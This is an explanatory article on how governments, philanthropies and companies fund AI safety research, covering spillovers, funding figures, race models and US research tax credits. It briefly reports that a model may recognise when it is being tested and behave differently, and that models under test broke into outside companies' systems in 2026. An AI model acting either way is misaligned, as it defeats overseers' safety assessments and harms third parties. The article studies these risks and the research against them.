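# Public funding for AI safety research shared by universities, nonprofits and companies

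## Who takes part and why public money is involved

AI safety research aims to make AI systems reliable, understandable, secure and responsive to human intent, and to measure their risks. Companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes do this research, sometimes in joint projects, and governments fund part of it or support it in other ways. Three examples show the range.

A robustness test measures whether a system keeps working properly under unusual inputs or deliberate attack. For example, researchers might test a chatbot that refuses to explain how to break into a computer network by writing several thousand requests that disguise the question as fiction or split it into harmless-looking pieces. The share of requests the chatbot answers is its failure rate, which the developer can try to lower and an outsider can measure again after the next update.

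In interpretability studies, researchers try to explain a model's behaviour, often by what happens inside it. They may want to know, for example, whether a model behaves well only in tests. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in a draft stock-market prospectus that a model may recognise when it is being tested, and called this a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess safety. To study this, researchers could record the model's internal computations during tests and ordinary use, look for a pattern that appears only in tests, then suppress it and see whether the behaviour changes.

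A safety protocol for deployment is a set of rules for putting a model to use. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic announced a simple one in late November 2026 that requires it to wait 14 days after training a new model before using that model in research on future models. Such a rule raises the research questions of what to check during the wait and which findings should extend it.

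DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, divides the field in a similar way. AI Forge, the joint programme it has developed with the US National Science Foundation (NSF), covers interpretability, adversarial robustness and "AI control", meaning methods for keeping a system within the limits its operators set. The UK's Alignment Project, a grant fund with several funders, has a narrower subject, alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body behind the fund, was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

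### Names in US official pages

US agencies have written "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" since President Trump ordered the change on 29 September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, so in federal documents it includes ordinary chatbots. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people.

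Both "artificial intelligence" and "Super Intelligence" will be in use for some time. Agencies need not change earlier regulations, contracts or grants, according to the text of the order in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, and the order does not change the wording of statutes. Anyone looking for funding should therefore search for both terms. The "Find funding in SI" link on NSF's web page *Super Intelligence* still opens a search for "artificial intelligence". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), appears as "CAISSI" in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The Canadian AI Safety Institute, one of the Alignment Project's backers, also goes by CAISI.

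### What each participant has and lacks

Frontier companies, the few firms that train the most capable models, have access to those models, including versions that nobody outside has seen, and the hardware to experiment on them. Anthropic reported $8.95 billion in computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Much of that goes on serving customers, but the Alignment Project's entire funding, a little over £27 million, would cover less than a day of these expenses.

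The companies also pay far more than universities. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, a June 2026 issue of the newsletter Transformer, Hashim put the median salary of US professors of philosophy, political science and economics between $80,000 and $124,000, and reported that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. These are not machine-learning salaries, so they give only a rough idea of the gap for technical researchers. Hashim thought access might tempt academics even more than money, because only insiders see the newest systems. But companies lack distance from their own products, so an outsider has little reason to take a company's word that a model it wants to sell is safe.

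Universities have that distance, as well as people from many fields. UK AISI expects progress on alignment to need contributions from fields including cognitive science, learning theory and information theory, and a company built around training models is unlikely to employ many specialists in all of them. Universities also train the students who will do the work in ten years, and academics are normally free to publish their results, including negative ones. There seems to be enough interest, as DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information ahead of AI Forge. But responding takes little effort and doesn't show that a department could run a serious experiment. To do that, a department needs computing power and access to models, and it has to keep its best people.

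Nonprofits can move faster than universities and answer to no shareholders, but they have no tuition fees or product revenue to rely on when a grant ends. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had secured that sum in commitments during 2025. Its principal supporters included Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The same few funders appear throughout the field. In the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from summer 2026, Coefficient Giving accounts for $400 million of the roughly $550 million listed for 2025.

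New donors may come mostly from AI companies. TNW, a technology news site, reported an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. TNW worried that independent scrutiny of frontier AI will come to depend on how much frontier companies are worth, which can change quickly. Anthropic reached a value of $2 trillion on its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, and had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the time Scripps News reported on its new safety measures later that month. Public budgets also fluctuate, but they are less closely tied to one industry's share prices.

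Governments can tax and spend, bring rivals together, and draw on information about security threats that they cannot share widely. These advantages help them test AI models on terms that few university groups could expect. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, some of them still unreleased. Developers often gave CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified settings.

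However, bringing organisations together is easier than getting results from them. NIST's AI safety consortium grew from about 200 members to about 280, yet FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found no public record of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. Governments also change their priorities, which makes it risky for a university to build a research group around those of one administration. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, and it and the consortium have both since dropped "safety" from their names.

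### Why a company may spend too little

The economic case for public money rests on spillovers, which are benefits of research that go to people other than those who paid for it. Suppose a company could spend $10 million to develop a better way of finding hidden faults in AI models, and expected to gain $6 million through fewer incidents and more confident customers. If it published the method, its rivals, their users and the public would gain another $20 million. The total benefit would be $26 million, but the company would lose $4 million, so it would not fund the project.

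More generally, let a project cost *c* and be worth *b* to the company and *s* to everyone else. The company goes ahead on its own if *b* > *c*, but the project is worth doing if *b* + *s* > *c*. Public money is useful when *b* < *c* < *b* + *s*. In the example, a little over $4 million of support would be enough to make the company go ahead. If *b* were already $12 million, the same support would buy no extra research, because the company would have gone ahead anyway. Economists use the term "additionality" for the research that happens only because of public money. But the company has a better idea of *b* than the funder does, and a reason to understate it.

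Much of the benefit of safety research plausibly goes to people outside the company that does it, because many of the people an AI failure would hurt are neither owners nor customers of the company that built the system. In 2026, models under test broke into the systems of outside companies. Research that prevents such a break-in benefits the company that would have been its victim, even though that company doesn't pay for the research.

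Competition also increases what a company gives up by working on safety. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen safety and security, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic said that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, and that its returns are unclear. This is not a neutral estimate, because lawyers use a prospectus to list everything that might go wrong. But it is consistent with *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), in which industry insiders said the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety.

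Companies do some safety work even without public money. Customers want reliable products, and DARPA tells companies that AI Forge will help prepare their systems for demanding national security work. Along with the delay, Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and Amodei described the decision as proactive. Some of the effort also protects the company's own property. Its restricted computing clusters, for example, make its models harder to steal. The spillover argument is weakest for that kind of work and much stronger for shared tests and published methods, which benefit rivals as much as the company that paid for them.

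A subsidy can lower the cost of a research project, but it cannot make up for lost time if the project puts a company six weeks behind its competitors. IFP, a US think tank, has proposed a different type of incentive for use if automated AI research crosses a threshold of severe risk. It would reward companies for moving staff and computing power from the risky activities to deploying existing AI more widely or making further automation safer.

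### How much money there is

There is no reliable total for public, philanthropic or corporate spending on AI safety research. The funder bulletin comes closest for philanthropy. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) and Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* each give a partial measure for companies. The figures below count different things, so they cannot be added together.

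| Who spends | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven philanthropic funders | About $0.55 billion in 2025; about $1.8 billion expected in 2026 | All AI safety grants, not only research; some money appears twice | *AI safety funder bulletin* (rows added up) |
| Governments, companies and charities together | Over £27 million | The Alignment Project as a whole | UK AI Security Institute |
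| US government | Over $700 million a year | NSF's investments in AI research of every kind | NSF |
| Anthropic | About 6% of computing power for AI research and development | Safety work, 13–20 July 2026, by the company's own estimate | EconoTimes |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | 373 of more than 11,000 staff | People in safety roles, by an outside count | Mint |

The philanthropic figures are the most useful, but they are rough. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving includes only the grants it made public. The 2026 figure for Longview Philanthropy, $350 million, is double its total for the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is for a programme that also covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The largest entry is better supported, because staff at Coefficient Giving wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*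 that they expected to move about $1 billion in AI grants from their main donor in 2026. The $2 billion in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* covers all the organisation's causes, including global health and animal welfare. How much of the total pays for research is unknown, because it also includes grants for training courses, policy work and media. Only a few entries, such as the $10 million science programme at Schmidt Sciences, are clearly for research.

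There is even less data on public spending. NSF's $700 million is the most that agency could be spending on safety research, and the true amount may be a small fraction of it. The Alignment Project's total mixes public and private money. Two of its backers, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, are also in the bulletin, so adding the project's total to the bulletin's figure could count some money twice.

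Companies disclose the least. Anthropic's draft prospectus contained no figure for spending on safety research. Applying the 6% figure to the company's whole computing bill would not give a reliable estimate, because it covers only research and development computing in a single week. The staff count, roughly 3% of staff, comes from Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles after the companies declined to provide numbers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low but again gave no figures. Anthropic objected that safety work runs through all its key teams, which may well be true and would make any headcount hard to interpret. Glass.ai also included temporary fellows and people who report bugs for a reward, which would raise the count.

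Better data would need the companies' cooperation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed measures for tracking how far AI is taking over AI research, including how companies divide their research spending. One aim is to find out whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety.

A public fund of a few tens of millions is small next to the roughly $1.8 billion expected from philanthropy, so to matter much it has to offer something donors cannot, such as access to models or the chance to work alongside the security services. Staff are also in short supply. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on its impact. A ministry that announces a large budget without hiring people who can judge proposals will run into the same limit.

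### The four means

A tax credit reduces the tax a company owes when it spends money on qualifying research, and several US proposals would create or enlarge one for AI safety. A grant pays for a project the funder has chosen, usually from competing applications, as in the Alignment Project. In a joint programme, government, companies and universities choose the research problems together and share the cost or the work, as planned for AI Forge. In-kind support is computing power, model access or staff time given instead of money.

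## Choosing what to fund and by which means

To choose among these means, a funder first identifies the research that is missing, then finds out why nobody does it, and only then picks the means that removes the cause. A funder that starts with the means it knows best, such as tax credits for a finance ministry or grants for a research council, may pick one that doesn't address the cause. For example, a tax credit does nothing for a university team that cannot get access to a model.

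The funder should describe the missing research narrowly enough that someone could later tell whether it exists. "Interpretability" is too broad, because companies and universities already do plenty of it. "A way to detect, on models from several companies, whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test" is about right. The funder can then ask the people best placed to do this work why they aren't doing it. Their answers will mostly concern profit, skills, computing power, model access or trust.

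Spillovers can turn a useful project into a loss for the company that funds it. The company also has to pay for the research before it knows whether anything will come of it, which makes the problem worse. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), spillovers and these upfront costs probably leave too little exploratory safety research, such as work on new ways to build AI systems. Refinements to a company's existing methods pay off sooner, so they need less public support.

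A shortage of skilled people takes longer to fix. If a funder spends heavily in a field with few experts, much of the money may go to raising their pay, as happened with a Dutch tax incentive that Taylor describes in the Belfer Center's *Supporting a Public Purpose in Research & Development* (2021). Studentships and permanent posts increase the number of researchers, but only after some years.

Computing power is the easiest of the five to buy. Model access is harder, because a university can pay to use a released model but, whatever its grant, can study the internal computations of a closed model only if the company agrees. Trust is missing when a company fears that its partners will tell rivals about a fault, or when academics fear that the company will block an embarrassing result. More money does not settle either worry, but a neutral host and written rules might.

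Two organisations that could do the same work may also be held back by different things. In the study of test recognition, a frontier company may simply be unwilling to spare computing power from its next product, while a university group may be eager but have no access. A tax credit might persuade the company, but the university group first needs the company's cooperation. If the funder pays the university's salaries before arranging access, it will be paying researchers while they wait for it.

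### Matching the means to the cause

The table compares the four means against the five causes and lists some practical differences. The entries on speed and administrative cost are rough judgments based on how each means works, not measurements.

| | Tax credit | Grant | Joint programme | In-kind support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No profit** | Helps if a company could do the work | Helps, and the funder can require publication | Helps partly, as partners share the cost | Helps partly, by lowering the cost |
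| **No skills** | Weak; may only raise pay | Helps over several years | Helps partly, as staff learn from each other | Helps only if the support includes staff time |
| **No computing power** | Helps only those who can pay first and claim later | Helps if the budget covers it | Helps if a partner contributes it | Direct remedy |
| **No model access** | No help | No help without a company's consent | Helps if a developer joins and agrees | Direct remedy if the developer provides it |
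| **No trust** | No help | Little help | Direct remedy, if the rules are good | Helps partly, through controlled access |
| **Who decides what is studied** | The company, within a legal definition | The funder, from researchers' proposals | The partners together | Researchers, within limits the provider sets |
| **Who can receive it** | Companies, mainly those that owe tax | Whoever the funder makes eligible | Members and their subcontractors | Researchers the provider approves |
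| **Speed** | Slow to legislate, then routine; money comes after the spending | Months from call to payment | Slow to start, because partners negotiate first | Quick for spare capacity, slow where security checks apply |
| **Cost to administer** | Low per claim, but audits are difficult | Moderate: selection and monitoring | High: negotiation, coordination and legal work | Moderate to high: security and technical help |

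According to Taylor, the government has the least oversight of research funded through tax credits and the most oversight of research funded through direct grants. Companies choose the research and report their own claims for a credit, so administration is light but the government has little say in what it funds. Research into better-targeted advertising, for instance, qualifies for the existing US credit. Taylor also argues that a credit rarely determines whether a company takes on long-term or speculative research, and that credits favour established firms with revenue over start-ups. A refundable credit, paid in cash to a claimant that owes too little tax to use it, would reduce the disadvantage to start-ups.

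A funder can also combine funding methods. Taylor proposed giving companies a credit for research staff who work on projects that a government agency has defined. For the test-recognition study, a government could give a university a grant and obtain model access from a developer as in-kind support, since the grant alone would be useless and the access alone might be too.

### How much of the money buys new research

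Suppose a company plans to spend $40 million on safety research next year. It then receives $10 million of public money for that research and spends $43 million in total. The public money has added only $3 million of research, even though an auditor could confirm that all $10 million paid for genuine safety work. The company now spends $33 million of its own money instead of $40 million, and it can use the other $7 million for anything, including building more capable models.

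In this example, the additionality is an invented 30 cents per public dollar. Economists have measured actual rates for tax credits and grants in other industries.

The $7 million is why some people worry that safety money ends up paying for capabilities. If the company puts more than $3 million of it into capability research, the subsidy will have paid for more new capability research than new safety research. If the company leaves it all in the bank, the subsidy is an expensive way to fund safety research but doesn't pay for capabilities.

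Only the company knows how much it had planned to spend. If it had planned to spend $35 million, $8 million of the $43 million is new research, but if it had planned to spend $43 million, none of it is. A funder can ask for a budget that the company approved before the scheme was announced, or pay for a project that the company had considered and rejected. Giving the money to a university lowers the risk of funding research that would have happened anyway, but doesn't remove it, because a philanthropic donor may respond to the public grant by moving its own money elsewhere.

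The size of the company also matters. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express, so $7 million is about two hours' revenue. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had about $131 billion on hand. Seven million dollars will not change what such a company can afford to build, and $10 million will not change what it can afford to spend on safety, so an unconditional grant makes little sense. The money would have more effect on a smaller developer that is short of cash, both on its safety work and on what it builds.

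### Subsidies in a race

A subsidy to one developer can also change what its rivals do. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model of this. Rival developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance makes a developer more likely to win the race, while more safety lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts all of them. If a developer uses an amount *x* of computing power for performance and *y* for safety, then:

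- performance *P* = *B* × *x*^β
- safety *S* = *A* × *y*^α / *P*^θ

*A* and *B* are the developer's productivity at each kind of work. The exponents α and β measure how fast results grow with computing power. At 0.5, four times the computing power gives twice the result. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. At θ = 0 it does not become harder, while at θ = 1 doubling performance halves safety unless the developer spends more on safety.

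A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so a developer with *P* = 3 beats a rival with *P* = 1 three times out of four. Safety, *S*, is the odds that a developer causes no disaster, so *S* = 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80% chance. The winner gets a prize worth 1 unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer suffers a loss, whoever caused it. Each developer chooses *x* and *y* to get the best expected result after paying for its computing power. Jensen and colleagues had a computer revise these choices repeatedly until they reached a Nash equilibrium, where no developer could gain by changing only its own choices.

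They first changed the price of computing power for everyone. If α = β = 0.5 and a lower price leads a developer to double both *x* and *y*, safety is multiplied by 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). It rises by about 19% when θ = 0.5 and falls by about 29% when θ = 2. In equilibrium between identical developers, cheaper computing power lowers safety whenever θ is greater than α/β. A government that subsidises chips or electricity for all AI developers, hoping they will spend some of the savings on safety, is therefore relying on θ being low.

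Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it believes that safety is expensive to achieve (that *A* is low). When only one developer can get the discount, they found that giving it to a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rival is typically better than giving it to the rival, but that giving it to one that is only slightly more safety-conscious often lowers overall safety.

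A simplified example with invented numbers shows how subsidizing the more careful of two developers can make disaster more likely. Assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that both developers start with equal chances of winning. If it won, the careful developer would avoid disaster 95% of the time and its rival 80% of the time, so the overall chance of a safe outcome is 87.5%. A subsidy raises the careful developer's chance of winning to 60%. The rival, now behind, moves computing power from safety to performance, which lowers its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins to 70%. The overall chance of a safe outcome falls to 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%.

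If the rival is instead reckless, with only a 30% chance of avoiding disaster, the overall chance of avoiding disaster starts at 62.5%. The same subsidy again raises the careful developer's chance of winning to 60%, but the rival has little safety spending to cut, so its own chance of avoiding disaster drops only to 28%. The overall chance rises to 68.2%, because the subsidy makes the much safer developer more likely to win and makes the rival only slightly less safe.

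This depends on the winner being the only source of danger. If either developer can cause a disaster, the chance of avoiding one is the product of their individual chances. With a reckless rival, that product starts at 28.5%, and after the subsidy it cannot exceed 28%, even if the careful developer becomes perfectly safe. Jensen and colleagues also found that their result in favour of the much more safety-conscious developer does not hold when every developer carries its own risk. AI companies can cause harm before anyone has won a race, as the break-ins by models under test in 2026 showed, so the assumption that either developer can cause a disaster deserves at least as much weight.

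The choice of which developer to subsidise also depends on how a careful developer is defined. When Jensen and colleagues defined it as one that expects greater losses from a disaster, they often found it better to subsidise the less careful developer, though that policy would be hard to defend politically. With a comfortable lead, the less careful developer can take more safety precautions, and the careful one will not drop many of its own to catch up.

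In the model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer always improves safety, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can focus on safety. That would take far more money than any safety fund has, and it would create a monopoly whose other harms the model leaves out. The result also fails if developers value better performance for its own sake, not only as a way to win. Even if one developer is a better recipient than another, it doesn't follow that either should get a subsidy. In one example where developers differed in productivity and θ was high, giving no subsidy was best.

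Jensen and colleagues checked most of these claims at a finite number of parameter values but did not prove them, and nobody knows the real value of θ for frontier models. The model is better as a warning than as a formula for choosing recipients. It also covers cheaper computing power for any purpose, rather than grants that pay only for safety. In his summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen wrote that simply changing prices is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably be much better.

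### The number of competitors

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled the same tension but paid more attention to the number of firms. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means systems that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between safety and speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry devotes a larger share to speed, and AGI, if it arrives, is more likely to lead to a catastrophe.

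They also found that a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms keep racing anyway. Dziuda explained in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that dropping out would not protect a firm from a catastrophe caused by another firm, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

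Subsidies that give each firm more resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical number. With fewer firms, subsidies can make AGI safer because firms spend some of the money on safety, but with more firms they make it more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A ministry that runs a safety fund can rarely limit the number of competitors, and it doesn't know whether today's handful of frontier companies is above or below the critical number.

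Two of the other policies in the paper are closer to what a research funder could do. One is to help a company commit credibly to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, since in the model its rivals then slow down too. The other is a public AI project that puts safety before speed. The first calls for caution because, in Jensen and colleagues' model, a rival that has fallen slightly behind may cut corners to catch up. A rival's likely response depends on how much it gains by getting ahead and how much risk it thinks it is taking. Neither model has been fitted to the behaviour of real AI companies.

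### Whether safety and performance compete for the same money

In both models, safety and performance compete for resources, but the models differ in whether those resources are limited, which affects what the $7 million in the earlier example would do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give each firm a limited pool, so money freed from safety can go into speed. Jensen and colleagues let developers buy as much computing power as they find worthwhile at the going price. Their payoff formula implies that a cash gift that didn't affect that price would change nothing, since the developer was already buying all the computing power it wanted.

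A frontier company seems to be somewhere in between. It can raise enormous sums, but it cannot immediately turn them into chips or experienced researchers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes the company's computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has usually exceeded capacity. If so, public support that frees up a company's computing power is more of a worry than support that frees up its cash. A government that lends such a company chips for safety experiments should check that the company does not respond by moving its own chips from safety to capability research.

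A company can do more safety research without doing less capability research if it takes the computing power from customers instead. In Gan's baseline, a company gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Raising the safety share to 14.8% by taking computing power only from customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%, without delaying any new capability. The 75% is part of an assumed scenario, and Gan does not offer it as a forecast. The comparison still shows that the trade-off between safety and speed depends partly on which activity loses computing power.

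Gan's recommendation changes when capability research uses more than about 64% of computing power, because slowing that research a little then affects customers less. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing power went to uses other than paying customers. That would put the company above the threshold, but the figure includes free users and internal use, so the share for research might be below 64%.

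Some work improves both safety and performance. A model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and easier to sell. Jensen and colleagues allow for this with a low or negative θ and give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a similar case, in which one company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. A travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice loses customers, so it will pay for a safer model or further train one itself. Competition generally leads these businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may still invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of its improvements.

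Tsoy limits the argument to everyday faults, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. A public funder can probably leave much of the work on everyday faults to the market. It has more reason to pay for research on rare and severe failures, which the buyer of a chatbot may never notice.

Subsidies are also harder to judge when safety research may advance capabilities. Gan tested rules that a regulator sets before it knows how safety research works. With his main budget, a wrong guess raised catastrophe risk by at most 0.15 percentage points when safety work did not advance capabilities. When it might, the increase could reach 5.9 points if customers can use all the computing power that research later frees. Reviewers should therefore ask how much each proposal would speed up the next model, even if all of the work is genuinely safety research.

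More safety research does not remove the reasons to race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three competing companies. Imposing a 25% safety share on each lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, while a common limit on the share of computing power for capability research lowered it to 4.1%. One company adopting the limit alone reduced the risk much less, because its rivals slowed only partly. These numbers come from the same assumed scenario, but it is plausible that a company with better safety methods would still gain by arriving first. A funder mainly concerned about speed will need a common rule, which none of the four means provides.

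Universities and nonprofits are mostly outside this race. A grant to a university group does not put a rival company behind, so it avoids the reaction that makes modest subsidies dangerous in Jensen and colleagues' model. This is a good reason to give universities and nonprofits unrestricted money and to attach conditions to money for frontier companies. The advantage shrinks if a group works so closely with one developer that only that developer can use the results.

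## Using existing research tax credits for joint work

The US tax system already repays a small part of what companies spend on university research. Section 41 of the Internal Revenue Code (*Credit for Increasing Research Activities*) covers most technical fields, so a company can use it for safety work without waiting for a new law. The company has to check whether the work qualifies, how much of the payment counts and how much the credit is worth.

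Suppose a frontier company wants to pay a US university $1 million to develop the test-recognition detector from the earlier example.

### Whether the work qualifies

According to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025), the US tax authority's guide to claiming the credit, research has to meet four conditions:

- The money goes on domestic research that the company can deduct under section 174A of the tax code.
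- The research aims to discover technological information.
- The company means to use that information in a new or improved "business component": a product, process, piece of software, technique, formula or invention that it sells, leases, licenses or uses in its own business.
- Substantially all of the work is part of a process of experimentation to improve function, performance, reliability or quality.

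The university study should pass because reliability is on the list of purposes and the company could use a working detector while training its next model. For safety research in general, the third condition is the hardest to meet. A bank that pays for the same study out of concern about AI has no product of its own to improve with the results. Even a frontier company might struggle to tie a theorem about all learning systems to one of its models. More widely useful results have weaker links to any single product, so the credit is poorly suited to the research with the largest spillovers.

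Some safety work does not qualify for the credit because the statute excludes routine quality-control testing and research on a product after its commercial production has begun. Running an existing safety test on each new version of a chatbot is probably routine, but inventing a new test probably isn't. It is less clear when commercial production begins for a model that its developer keeps updating. A company would have a stronger claim to the credit if the contract covered models it had not yet released.

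The IRS holds software for internal use to a stricter standard only if it serves general and administrative functions, such as finance and human resources. The stricter standard therefore doesn't apply to a tool that monitors a model for signs of deception, even if it is used only internally.

Research in the social sciences, arts or humanities does not qualify. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualified research for taxable years beginning before January 1, 1986* defines the social sciences and humanities as everything outside laboratory science, engineering and technology, and gives a new economic theory as an example. This definition is from an older version of the rules, but it suggests that a study of how people come to trust chatbots, or a model of competition between AI developers, would not qualify. Cognitive science, one of the fields that UK AISI wants to draw into alignment research,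 may or may not qualify.

Work outside the United States and its territories does not qualify either. If a contract covers work in two countries, only the US part counts. A US company that pays a British university for an experiment in Britain therefore gets no credit, even if the result is useful in the United States.

For tax years beginning after 2025, the IRS requires many claimants of the research credit to list their largest business components and the research spending on each. A company that claims the credit for work done by a university will then have to assign that work to a particular component. The list could eventually give the government a better idea of what the credit pays for, although its broad categories do not distinguish safety research from other research.

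### When someone else pays

The credit does not cover research "to the extent funded by any grant, contract, or otherwise" by another person or a government, so a company cannot claim it on spending covered by a public grant. If a company spends $1 million on wages for a safety project, keeps the right to use the results and receives a $600,000 grant, only the remaining $400,000 counts toward the credit. If it keeps no substantial rights in the research, none of the spending counts, even if it spent more than it received.

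The regulation lets a company count more of its costs toward the credit if it can document all of them. In one example, a company receives $120 for a project that costs $150, of which $126 would normally qualify. Subtracting the whole payment from the $126 leaves $6 in qualifying costs. With full records, the company may instead spread the payment over all its costs, including those that never qualified, which leaves $25.20.

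A government prize for a working detector does not reduce a company's credit, but a grant of the same size would, because money that depends on success is not funding in this sense. Companies use such distinctions. Taylor wrote in the Belfer Center brief that some take government contracts and also claim credits on the costs.

When a company hires researchers, the credit goes to whichever party bears the financial risk of failure, according to Tax Notes, a US tax publication. The company can claim if it must pay whatever the outcome, but the researcher may claim instead if payment is due only on success. The company must also have signed the agreement before the work began and have a right to the research, according to the National Law Review's *The IRS Achievement*. That right does not have to exclude the university, which can still publish. In one of the regulation's examples, both parties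 hold substantial rights.

A university normally owes no income tax on its research, so it loses nothing when the company claims the credit. A commercial testing firm could lose a credit it would otherwise use. In a Tax Court case published by Tax Notes (2021), the IRS argued that the engineering company Enercon could not claim the credit for a customer's project because the contract left Enercon no substantial rights to the research. A start-up that tests models for a frontier company and signs away all its results would face the same argument.

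### What the payment is worth

Once the work qualifies, the company adds up its qualified research expenses, the spending used to calculate the credit. For work in its own laboratories, it counts wages, supplies and some rented computing. For research contracted to a university, it counts 65% of the payment. It counts 75% if the contractor is a qualified research consortium, meaning a tax-exempt organisation that exists mainly to do scientific research, is not a private foundation and does the work for at least two unrelated taxpayers.

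Most of the sums below use the alternative simplified credit, which a company can choose instead of the regular one. Let *Q* be the company's qualified research expenses this year and *M* its average over the previous three years. Then:

credit = 14% × (*Q* − ½*M*)

An extra $1 million of wages raises *Q* by $1 million and the credit by $140,000. But it also raises the average, *M*, by $333,333 in each of the next three years, which lowers each year's credit by 14% of half that amount, or $23,333. After three years the company has lost $70,000 of the original $140,000.

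| Who does the extra $1 million of work | Amount that counts | Credit this year | Reduction in each of the next three years | Left after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff (all wages) | $1,000,000 | $140,000 | $23,333 | $70,000 |
| A qualified research consortium | $750,000 | $105,000 | $17,500 | $52,500 |
| A university | $650,000 | $91,000 | $15,167 | $45,500 |

Another rule reduces these amounts. A company must either lower its deduction for research costs by the amount of the credit or accept 79% of the credit. With the second option, the credit for the university contract is $71,890 this year and $35,945 after three years, or less than four cents per dollar.

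If the company renews the contract every year, its credit before that reduction is $91,000 in the first year, $75,833 in the second, $60,667 in the third and $45,500 in each later year.

The table often makes a university contract look worse than it is, because few projects consist only of wages. A company cannot count its own chips or buildings, but the 65% applies to the whole price of the research contract, including the university's charges for equipment and overheads. A company that did the project itself with $650,000 of wages and $350,000 of hardware it owns would also earn $91,000. Rented computing counts only if the machines are off the company's premises and the company neither operates them nor is their primary user, so a company that rents an entire cluster for itself may be unable to count the rent.

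The consortium rate does little to encourage joint work. Two companies that jointly commission a study from a qualifying nonprofit get an extra $14,000 in tax credits per $1 million spent in the first year, falling to $7,000 after three years. The legal fees for their agreement could easily use up that amount.

Most of what the government pays through this credit is unrelated to any decision to hire a university. Despite the credit's name, a company does not have to increase its research to get it. A company that spends a steady $100 million a year on qualified research receives $7 million every year. If a fast-growing company's qualified expenses were $100 million, $200 million and $400 million in the last three years and are $800 million now, its credit is $95.7 million, and the university contract would add $91,000.

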